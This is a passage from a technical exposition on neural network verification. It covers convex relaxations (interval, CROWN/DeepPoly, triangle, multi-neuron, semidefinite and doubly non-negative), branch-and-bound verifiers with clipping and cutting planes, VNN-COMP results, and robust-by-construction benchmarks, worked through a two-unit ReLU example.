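On the square, $|t_1| + |t_2|$ equals twice the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, so it is at most 2 and the true maximum of $f$ is 2. Most of the relaxations below overestimate this maximum because they allow $|t_1| + |t_2|$ to exceed 2.

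### Intervals and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation carries a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for each unit through the network. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the earlier unit's upper bound and each negative weight by the earlier unit's lower bound, then adds the products. To get the lower bound, it swaps the two bounds. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. The whole computation takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the network once.

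In the example, $t_1$ and $t_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and the bound on $f$ is 4. But $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$, so both units cannot output 2 at once. Interval bounds ignore every dependency between units, including the fact that they share inputs.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of those connections. CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods of this kind, bound each unit by straight lines. Suppose that $t$ lies between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$, so that the unit is unstable, meaning it can be either active or inactive. Then

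$$\alpha t \;\le\; z \;\le\; \frac{U(t - L)}{U - L} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The method starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces a unit with its upper line if the unit's current coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative, and it continues until only the inputs are left. In the example, $L = -2$ and $U = 2$, so the upper line is $z \le 1 + t/2$ and

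$$z_1 + z_2 \;\le\; 2 + \tfrac12(t_1 + t_2) \;=\; 2 + x_1 \;\le\; 3.$$

Here $x_2$ cancels, which it cannot do in interval arithmetic because two separate ranges replace it. Most of the extra computation comes from the hidden units, because each unit's $L$ and $U$ are themselves bounds that require further backward passes through the earlier layers.

The lower line can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. If both units use the same $\alpha$, then $f \ge \alpha(t_1 + t_2) = 2\alpha x_1 \ge -2\alpha$. Slope 0 gives a bound of 0, which is the true minimum and matches the interval bound, while slope 1 gives the looser bound −2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, describes how DeepPoly and one version of CROWN use slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines. The later α-CROWN tunes all the slopes by gradient ascent. It can stop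 at any time because every slope in the range gives a valid bound.

### The triangle and its barrier

The triangle relaxation keeps the upper line and the two lower lines $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge t$. These three inequalities enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between $L$ and $U$. Applying them to every unit gives a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of units.

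On the example, the linear program also gives 3. It reaches this value at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, where both units have input 1 and the relaxation allows both outputs to be 1.5 instead of 1. For a real ReLU, $2z - t = |t|$, so the upper line $z \le 1 + t/2$ is equivalent to $|t| \le 2$. The triangle applies this bound to each unit separately, so its value for $|t_1| + |t_2|$ in the formula for $f$ can reach 4.

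In 2019, Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that the fast propagation methods of the time all relaxed the triangle program further, so none could give a better bound than the program itself. Salman and colleagues also solved the program for real networks and found that its bounds were often far from the true values.

The barrier affects even a network that computes the larger of two numbers. On the unit square, $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation gives $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$, which yields a bound of 1.5. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Baader and colleagues that the triangle relaxation is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this function, so rewriting the network does not help.

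Tjandraatmadja and colleagues got past the barrier while still treating one unit at a time. The triangle is the best convex relaxation of a unit as a function of the single number $t$. They instead treated the unit as a function of all the inputs that feed it, each within its own interval, and worked out the tightest convex relaxation of that. For the two units in the example, the new upper bounds are

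$$z_1 \le 1 + x_1, \quad z_1 \le 1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 \le 1 + x_1, \quad z_2 \le 1 - x_2.$$

The second holds because $x_1 \le 1$ and $1 + x_2$ is never negative, and the others hold for similar reasons. Adding the second and the fourth gives the exact bound $f \le 2$. For the maximum function, the same method gives $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, so its bound is exact too.

The improvement can grow with the number of inputs. Consider a unit that adds $n$ inputs, each between −1 and 1. When half of the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the unit outputs 0. The triangle relaxation allows any output up to $n/2$ at this point, whereas the new relaxation allows only 0, because a corner of a box is not an average of other points in the box. The new relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities for a unit, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found an algorithm that identifies the most violated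 one in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a solver can add them as needed. Even their fast propagation version verified more images than the full triangle program.

### Several units at once

Another way past the barrier is to relax several units jointly. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced k-ReLU in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. The method divides the units of a layer into groups of $k$. Each group has up to $2^k$ patterns of active and inactive units, and is linear in each. The method uses known relations among the units' inputs to compute a convex region that contains all of these linear pieces.

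In the example, $t_1 + t_2 = 2x_1$ and $t_1 - t_2 = 2x_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, so the pair $(t_1, t_2)$ lies in a diamond rather than a square. The joint relaxation then includes the inequality

$$2z_1 + 2z_2 - t_1 - t_2 \le 2.$$

For exact ReLUs, this means that $|t_1| + |t_2| \le 2$, which the triangle relaxation does not enforce. It follows that $z_1 + z_2 \le 1 + x_1 \le 2$. Singh and colleagues illustrate their method with the same two units but double the second one's weight. The triangle relaxation bounds $z_1 + 2z_2$ by 5. The joint bound is 4, since $z_1 + z_2 \le 2$ and $z_2 \le 2$, and the network attains this value at $(1, -1)$.

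On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 units, the box enclosing all possible outputs had a volume of $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ when units were relaxed one at a time, $5.1 \times 10^7$ when they were relaxed in pairs and $3.0 \times 10^5$ in triples. Those volumes exaggerate the improvement, because the box has ten dimensions. Compared with single units, pairs shortened its sides by a factor of about five on average, and triples by about eight. The computation needed to find the exact region for a group of $k$ units grows quickly with $k$, so for larger groups the method combines the regions of smaller subsets.

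Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation by treating only two or three units jointly. They choose the units with a score adapted from case-splitting verifiers, which have to estimate which unit's uncertainty loosens the bound most. The method builds four types of joint inequality for two units and 20 for three. To make each inequality as tight as it can, the method computes a bound for every pattern of active and inactive units in the group and keeps the loosest, which is valid for all the patterns.

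One experiment compared three versions of the verifier Marabou on 344 robustness queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. With DeepPoly alone, Marabou solved 202. Adding joint bounds for a few units (the partial version) raised this to 301, while adding them for nearly all unstable units (the full version) reduced it to 94, because computing the bounds used up the time. The results varied a lot between networks. On one with eight layers of 100 units, the partial version solved 98 of 100 queries, DeepPoly alone 33 and the full version none. On another, which included multiplications and a softmax, the full version solved all 36 queries and the partial version 29. These networks are small by the standards of the field, and the comparison does not include the GPU-based verifiers that handle larger ones.

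### Why joint relaxations are still incomplete

It might seem that a large enough group would always give the exact answer. Mao and colleagues proved that it does not, even when the relaxation treats every unit in a layer jointly and as tightly as convexity permits. One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a hidden layer

$$u_1 = \mathrm{relu}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{relu}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

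Further ReLU units compute the output $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. Its true minimum is 1. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both positive, their sum is $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If either is zero, its term alone contributes 1.

The inputs $(-1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ produce the hidden values $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. A layer-by-layer relaxation passes a convex set from one layer to the next, and any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint, $(1,1)$, where the output is 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by a million increases the error to a million.

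Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem either. If a method can treat 99% of a network's layers jointly, Mao and colleagues insert extra layers that pass values along unchanged, until the two parts that need to be considered together are too far apart for the method to treat jointly. For any fixed fraction below 100%, there are networks on which the method's error is arbitrarily large. They extend the result to other activation functions, such as tanh, and suggest renaming the "single-neuron barrier" the "universal convex barrier".

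They also found two ways to restore completeness. One is to replace the network with another that computes the same function. Every ReLU network has such a replacement, with extra units that carry the input forward, on which the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. For some functions, a much weaker relaxation is enough. For example, a network can find the largest of many numbers by comparing them in pairs, and a relaxation can bound each comparison exactly by linking a single ReLU output to all the inputs of its layer. The triangle relaxation is inexact even for two numbers.

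The other way is to divide the input set into pieces that each stay convex through every layer, a form of case splitting. Both remedies are consistent with the NP-hardness of verification, because computing the tightest relaxation of a wide layer can take exponential time, and the number of pieces can be exponential.

### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, relate units differently. They use the three polynomial conditions for a ReLU given earlier, among them $z^2 = zt$, and write each input range $l \le x \le u$ as $x^2 \le (l+u)x - lu$. They then replace each product of two variables with an entry of a matrix that must be positive semidefinite. This is level one of the general hierarchy, applied to these constraints.

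In the example, the matrix has five rows, one each for the constant 1, the two inputs and the two units. As in the proof about maximum cut, its entries are inner products of vectors, so the solver in effect chooses the vectors $\vec e$, $\vec x_1$, $\vec x_2$, $\vec z_1$ and $\vec z_2$. The vector $\vec e$ stands for the constant 1 and has length 1. The relaxation assigns each variable the inner product of its vector with $\vec e$. The input constraints require $\vec x_1$ and $\vec x_2$ to have length at most 1.

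The constraint $z^2 = zt$ becomes $\vec z \cdot (\vec z - \vec t\,) = 0$. It places the tip of $\vec z$ on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the tip of $\vec t$. The centre of that sphere is $\vec t/2$ and its radius is $\|\vec t\,\|/2$, so

$$\vec z \cdot \vec e \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\vec t \cdot \vec e + \|\vec t\,\|\big).$$

Adding this for the two units gives

$$f_{\text{SDP}} \;\le\; \vec x_1 \cdot \vec e + \tfrac12\big(\|\vec x_1 + \vec x_2\| + \|\vec x_1 - \vec x_2\|\big).$$

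The first term is at most 1. The squares of the two lengths in brackets add up to $2\|\vec x_1\|^2 + 2\|\vec x_2\|^2$, which is at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most $2\sqrt2$. The bound is therefore $1 + \sqrt2$, or about 2.41. The solver can reach it by setting $\vec x_1 = \vec e$ and making $\vec x_2$ a unit vector at right angles to $\vec e$.

No real set of inputs corresponds to that solution. In it, $x_1$ has average 1 and average square 1, so $x_1$ would always have to be 1. For each unit to output as much as the relaxation allows, $t_1$ and $t_2$ would each always have to be $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. But their sum must be $2x_1 = 2$, which no choice of signs gives. The SDP relates the two units through averages of products, so it constrains them more than the triangle does, but not enough to rule out this combination.

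The SDP's advantage over the triangle grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer with $m$ units and $d$ inputs, where each weight is randomly 1 or −1 and each input lies between −1 and 1. When all the inputs are zero, each unit outputs 0, but the triangle allows an output of $d/2$, so its bound on the sum of the units' outputs is at least $md/2$. With high probability, the SDP's bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. If $m = d = n$, the first expression grows as $n^2$ and the second as $n^{1.5}$.

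They also tested both methods on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack column shows errors from images the network already misclassified and from those it misclassified after a gradient-based attack. A valid method can certify only the remaining images.

| How the network was trained | Errors under attack | Not certified by the SDP | Not certified by the triangle program |
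|---|---|---|---|
| To have a small bound on its gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| To make the triangle program tight | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Against attacks only | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The triangle program is nearly useless except on the network trained for it, where only about 20% of the hidden units can switch between active and inactive for a typical image, compared with about 75% on the first network. The SDP works on all three networks, but it took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 minutes for the triangle program, and none of the networks had more than 500 hidden units. The SDP also relies on methods that take less computation. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the interval bounds on the hidden layers, it left over 90% of the images uncertified.

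### The exact program and its closest tractable relative

Brown and colleagues showed how to make a program of this kind exact. They first rewrite the problem in nonnegative variables. Each unit contributes its output $z$ and the amount $v = z - t$ by which its input $t$ falls below zero, and at least one of these is always zero. Each inequality contributes a slack, such as $1 + x_2$ for the constraint $x_2 \ge -1$. They then require the matrix of products to be completely positive, meaning that it factors as $BB^\top$ with no negative entry in $B$.

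This condition removes the false solutions. Each column of $B$, suitably scaled, is a list of nonnegative quantities that satisfies the network's equations, so the matrix describes an average over real runs. The largest possible average of the function equals its maximum, which is 2 in the example. The program is convex and has a linear objective, and all the difficulty of verification lies in the requirement that the matrix be completely positive. Even testing whether a given matrix meets this requirement is NP-hard. The program does not contradict the universal barrier, because it treats all the layers together.

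The doubly non-negative relaxation replaces complete positivity with two conditions that are easy to test. The matrix must be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. The second condition excludes the false solution that gives the basic SDP its bound of $1 + \sqrt2$, or about 2.41. In that solution, the entry for the product of $v_1$ and $1 + x_2$ is $\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2} - 1$, or about −0.29, although neither quantity can be negative. No other solution of the basic SDP reaches that bound, so the doubly non-negative bound on the example is strictly smaller. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Brown and colleagues in which leaving out the non-negativity condition produced relative errors of between $10^2$ and $10^4$.

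Zhang and colleagues try to solve this relaxation faster. They replace the full $n \times n$ matrix with $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has only two columns. This reduces the unknowns from about $n^2/2$ to $2n$, but the new problem is not convex. A solver may stop at a local maximum that lies below the true worst case and is therefore not a valid bound, so the method needs a second step to prove that the solution is globally optimal. In earlier work on the basic SDP, a unique set of multipliers determined whether the solution was optimal. The non-negativity conditions allow many sets, so Zhang and colleagues search for one that proves optimality.

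On random networks with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output, the method matched the exact answer 95% of the time. In tests on wider and deeper random networks, the relaxation was exact in all but two cases, and the two-column search found the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100% of queries, depending on the architecture. The networks were tiny and untrained. On a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 units, the two-column search still worked where a direct solver ran out of memory, but that comparison leaves out the second step. This step currently solves an SDP as large as the original one, so obtaining a certified bound does not yet take less computation.

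### Semidefinite bounds inside linear propagation

An alternative to solving a large SDP faster is to use semidefinite reasoning to derive better lines for linear bound propagation. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this when the input set is a ball of radius $\rho$, meaning that the squares of all the pixel changes add up to at most $\rho^2$. Ordinary linear propagation computes its lines for the smallest box around the ball. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of that box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is.

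For two units that receive $x_1$ and $x_2$ from a disc of radius 1, the box gives

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2) \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) + 1.$$

On the disc, $|x_1| + |x_2|$ is at most $\sqrt2$ rather than 2, so the constant 1 can be reduced to $\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}$. The bound on the sum then falls from 1.71 to 1.41, which is exact. With $n$ units, the constant falls from $n/2$ to $\sqrt n/2$. Chiu and colleagues solve the SDP for a layer by hand. Their formula for the constant adds one adjustable parameter per layer, whereas a full SDP would add about $n^2$.

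On an image classifier with 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters, α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the test images, while SDP-CROWN certified 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. An attack showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers certified 47.5% in about a second. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours any method that works with balls.

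The shortcut is also less tight than a full SDP. On a small digit classifier, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of the images in 2.5 seconds each, while a full SDP certified 53% in about 18 minutes each. The 53% figure may be too high, because in a later test that reused this network and radius, an attack left only 50.5% of images correctly classified. If the images were the same 200, the full SDP must have certified at least five images that an attack can break, unless the attack results are wrong.

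That later test comes from *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which traces much of SDP-CROWN's looseness to how it passes a ball from layer to layer. A weight matrix stretches and tilts the ball into an ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in a larger ellipsoid aligned with the axes. If the tilted ellipsoid is narrow in a slanting direction, the enclosure can be far too wide. The new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid and also adjusts the slopes of the upper lines, which SDP-CROWN takes from α-CROWN.

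Keeping the tilted shape requires a large, dense matrix to be positive semidefinite. The method replaces this requirement with scaled diagonal dominance, the condition behind SDSOS, which takes less computation. This condition can be very weak when many variables interact. In a convolutional layer, however, two inputs interact only if they appear together in one of the layer's small windows, so most of the matrix is zero. The experiments on the networks below used the tilted shape only in the first layer.

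None of these five networks was trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. The figures are percentages of images certified, except in the last column, which gives the upper limit on that percentage established by an attack.

| Network | Radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with case splitting | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 0.15 | 3 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
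| Digits, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| Colour images, normal training | 8/255 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| Colour images, adversarial training | 32/255 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| Colour images, second adversarial network | 32/255 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

Without case splitting, the new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image, and SDP-CROWN took 7 to 8. Multiplying Lipschitz constants certified nothing on any of the five networks. So a modest amount of extra computation made the bounds much tighter, although the networks are small and convolutional, and the input sets are balls, where α-CROWN is weakest.

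### Where the ordering breaks down

Only parts of this ladder behave like the general hierarchy, in which a single number sets the level and the bounds converge to the exact answer. The triangle program is at least as tight as linear propagation with the same bounds on the hidden units. The doubly non-negative relaxation lies between the basic SDP and the completely positive program in tightness, and it is the lowest level of Parrilo's hierarchy of increasingly close approximations to the completely positive matrices.

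Other relaxations have no fixed order of tightness. Linear propagation with a badly chosen slope gave a lower bound of −2 on the example, where intervals gave 0. The basic SDP is tighter than the triangle on two units but can be looser on one. For a single ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, the SDP uses the input bounds only through the constraint $x^2 \le 2x + 3$. At $x = 0$, it allows an output of up to $\sqrt3/2$, or about 0.87, whereas the triangle allows up to 0.75.

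A solver can impose both sets of constraints and get a bound at least as good as either set gives alone. This doesn't improve the bound in the two-unit example, because the false solution with the value 2.41 has outputs of about 1.21, which are within the triangle's limit of 1.5.

The group size $k$ in k-ReLU does not behave like a level number in a hierarchy. A larger $k$ guarantees a tighter bound only if the new groups contain the old ones. In the network that computes the larger of two numbers, only one unit is unstable, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle for every $k$ and gives a bound of 1.5, while the single-unit relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues gives 1. Once $k$ covers a whole layer, there is no higher level to try, even though the gap may still be arbitrarily large.

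## Exact verification by splitting into cases

When a relaxation is too loose to settle a query, a verifier can apply the same relaxation to smaller cases. Branch and bound splits the query into cases, computes a bound for each that is quick to compute, drops every case whose bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. The property is proved once no cases remain, and disproved if the search finds a counterexample.

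Verifiers split a query into cases either by fixing an unstable neuron as active in one case and inactive in the other, or by cutting the input set in two.

### One split at a time

In the two-unit example, linear propagation gives $f \le 2 + x_1 \le 3$, which is too loose to prove that $f$ never exceeds 2.5.

Suppose the verifier splits on the first unit. If that unit is inactive, $z_1 = 0$ and $f = z_2 \le 1 + t_2/2 \le 2$, which proves the claim in this case. If it is active, $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and the bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the second unit. With both units active, $f = 2x_1 \le 2$. With only the first active, $f = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$. These three cases prove the claim and give the exact maximum, 2.

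Cutting the input square at $x_1 = 0$ narrows the range of each unit's input, which brings the upper line closer to the ReLU. The bound becomes 1.33 on the left half and 2.67 on the right. Cutting the right half at $x_2 = 0$ gives 2.5 on both quarters, so three boxes prove the claim. The true maximum is 2, but no finite number of cuts proves that $f \le 2$, because the bound on a square of side $h$ in the corner at $(1,1)$ is $2 + h/2$.

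Fixing units always finishes in principle, because once every unstable unit is fixed, a linear program settles the case exactly. That program has to include the conditions that define the case, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. The verifier α,β-CROWN includes these conditions in linear propagation through adjustable multipliers, the β in its name, and tunes these multipliers together with the slopes α. For small networks, it can also pass the exact problem to a mixed-integer solver.

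With $u$ unstable neurons, there can be $2^u$ cases, although a good bound settles many early, as in the example. Splitting the range of each of $d$ inputs once gives $2^d$ boxes, so verifiers usually split the input set when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, and fix neurons when the input is an image.

### Why cheap bounds win

A tighter bound settles cases after fewer splits. If it removes $k$ levels of splitting from every branch, it reduces the number of cases by a factor of $2^k$. This saves time overall only if each case takes less than $2^k$ times as long.

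Linear propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once. A linear programming solver takes a long sequence of steps for each case, each depending on the one before. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared a GPU method for tightening the bounds on hidden units with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. Both had average errors below 0.001, but the GPU method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, about 880 times as long, even when stopped after ten iterations. At that ratio, a solver-based bound would have to save almost ten levels of splitting on every branch to be worth using.

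### Clipping away what is already proved

The method of Zhou and colleagues makes use of information that verifiers usually throw away. In the example, the bound $f \le 2 + x_1$ doesn't prove $f \le 2.5$ on the whole square, but it does prove it wherever $x_1 \le 0.5$. Only the strip with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 needs more work. There, each unit's input lies between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line is $z \le 0.8(t + 0.5)$ and

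$$f \;\le\; 0.8\,(2x_1 + 1) \;\le\; 2.4.$$

This proves the claim without any split.

The boundary of the unproved region usually runs at a slant. Relaxed clipping replaces the region with the smallest box around it, using a formula that takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Complete clipping keeps the slanted condition and uses it to tighten the bounds on individual units. Suppose that $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ in some case, and that a unit receives $2x_1 + x_2$. The smallest box around this half of the square is the whole square, so relaxed clipping leaves the unit's upper bound at 3. But for any $\beta \ge 0$,

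$$2x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; 2x_1 + x_2 - \beta(x_1 + x_2),$$

and $\beta = 1$ gives $2x_1 + x_2 \le x_1 \le 1$. The best $\beta$ is either zero or a value that makes some input's coefficient vanish, so the method can sort the candidates and find it exactly. With several conditions it adjusts one multiplier at a time, and it can stop early because every choice of nonnegative multipliers gives a valid bound.

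The conditions take almost no extra computation to obtain. Some are bounds on the output, as in the strip above, and others come from the neurons the search has already fixed.

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and counted the cases on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input set. The times are totals over the queries it verified.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
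|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96% but the running time by only 27%. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN processed about 1.2 million cases per second, so it is hard to save time with a method that does more computation on each case. On the database and streaming networks, complete clipping halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the running time.

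On harder problems, the search needed the extra tightness to finish. In one, the verifier had to prove that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a large range of states. The search without clipping did not finish in three days. It took 2.6 billion cases and 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and 1.1 billion cases and 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger range of states, only the search with complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

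### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that removes false solutions from a relaxation without removing any real counterexample. The joint inequality $2z_1 + 2z_2 - t_1 - t_2 \le 2$ from the two-unit example is one. The verifier can also derive cutting planes from cases it has already ruled out. Let $s_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has unit 5 active and unit 9 inactive. Any counterexample must then satisfy $s_5 - s_9 \le 0$. A relaxation that treats the $s_i$ as fractions can use this inequality in every other branch, including those where neither unit is fixed.

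BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN, infers cuts from the search. On four sets of image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues compared how many queries were verified with cuts, with clipping and with both. The last column gives the upper limit on how many queries any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | Neither | Cuts | Clipping | Both | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
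| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

The two techniques help in different places, and together they prove more than either alone. On CIFAR-100, though, 37 queries remained undecided even with both.

### What the competitions measure

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests these tools on common problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each team chose one of three equally priced cloud machines. One had 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two had fewer processors and one GPU, with either 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. The time limits for a benchmark's queries could total at most six hours, so a set of 200 image queries allowed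 about 100 seconds each. Answers earned points under the scheme described earlier, and the organizers scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100.

α,β-CROWN won with 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries solved, or 95%. The results of the 2026 competition, presented in Lisbon in July, were similar. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, again the winner, solved 3,164 of 3,373 regular queries, or 94%, in a field of 13 tools. However, 1,080 queries in each year came from the chatbot-safety benchmark, whose classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters. Without them, the shares are 92% and 91%.

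The largest network in either year was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A frontier-scale model is more than a thousand times larger. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on VGG16 and some other networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image generators | up to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 solved |
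| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 solved |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | up to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 solved |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 of 6 refuted |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 proved |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 queries change a single pixel, and the other two very large families have at most five inputs. On the Collins Aerospace network, which has the most inputs, the tools found only counterexamples, so the result does not show that anyone can prove properties over a million inputs. The transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved fewer than two-thirds of the queries, though the benchmark lowers that share by leaving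 out the easiest ones.

The 2026 results on ACAS Xu give a rough measure of how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, does not split. It tries a gradient attack, then linear propagation with tuned slopes, and stops if neither works. It proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved all 139 that hold. When researchers first verified these networks, some queries ran for days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every query within the 116-second limit.

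Another benchmark consists of networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, much as in the hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 problems, although trying every assignment for the largest would take $2^{100}$ steps.

Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108 queries with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines known techniques with a GPU-based search that they think may be new. A capable verifier is apparently no longer very hard to build, at least for people who know what to ask a coding agent for.

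In both years, the organizers concluded that the best tools combine linear propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. They also had trouble determining which answers were right. In 2025, the tool NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of these answers conflicted. Under the strict rule for checking counterexamples, NNV lost no points and came first on the benchmark. When the organizers allowed a numerical tolerance of one part in a million, 19 of its answers counted as wrong and it came last. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. The organizers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that others can check.

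### Networks known to be robust

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) build networks whose robustness they can prove by hand, so that any failure to verify one is due to a weak verifier and not a fragile model.

One construction puts a small piece in front of a network of any size. For each input, it computes

$$t + \mathrm{relu}(a - x) + \mathrm{relu}(x - b),$$

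which equals $t$ whenever $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$. Every allowed input therefore reaches the large network as the same point, and the output never changes, however deep or wide that network is. Another construction calculates the exact distance to the nearest counterexample with a mixed-integer solver, then asks about a slightly smaller distance.

A third exploits the weakness of treating units separately. Two units receive the same number $s$ plus different constants, as in

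$$\mathrm{relu}(s + 0.1) - \mathrm{relu}(s).$$

This difference is never negative, because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows. But if $s$ ranges from −1 to 1, the triangle relaxation allows the difference to fall to −0.45. One split corrects the error for one pair. Suppose a network averages 100 such pairs, each with its own input, and the property holds by only a tiny margin. Each split pair can contribute at most 0.1 to offset the 0.45 lost on each unsplit pair, so every branch has to split more than 80 pairs. Verification then takes more than $2^{80}$ cases, even though the property can be proved in one sentence. A relaxation that treated the two units of each pair jointly would need no splits.

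Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on networks of these and other kinds, including convolutional and attention networks. They found several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in one implementation, and different constructions exposed different weaknesses. These networks expose verifiers that fail to prove true properties, which complements *SoundnessBench*, whose planted counterexamples expose verifiers that claim to prove false ones. Because the networks are designed rather than trained, the results show where a verifier fails but not how often it would fail on models that people use.

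## How looseness grows with width, depth and attention

Verifiers fail on the networks of paired units because a hundred small errors all push the bound in the same direction. Ordinary networks have a similar problem, and each layer also passes its errors on to the next. A sound bound must allow for the worst combination of these errors unless the method can prove that they partly cancel.

### Why small errors compound

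The linear layer in the two-unit example turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$. Applying it twice gives $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, so inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation gives −2 to 2 after the first layer and −4 to 4 after the second, because the intervals allow both outputs of the first layer to equal 2 at once, which no input in this range can produce. After 20 such layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

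Wide layers make this much worse. Suppose each layer has $n = 4{,}096$ units and random weights with mean zero and variance $1/n$, a common scale for the starting weights of a network. The average size of a weight is then $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. If every unit in one layer can move by $r$, the interval for a unit in the next layer has radius

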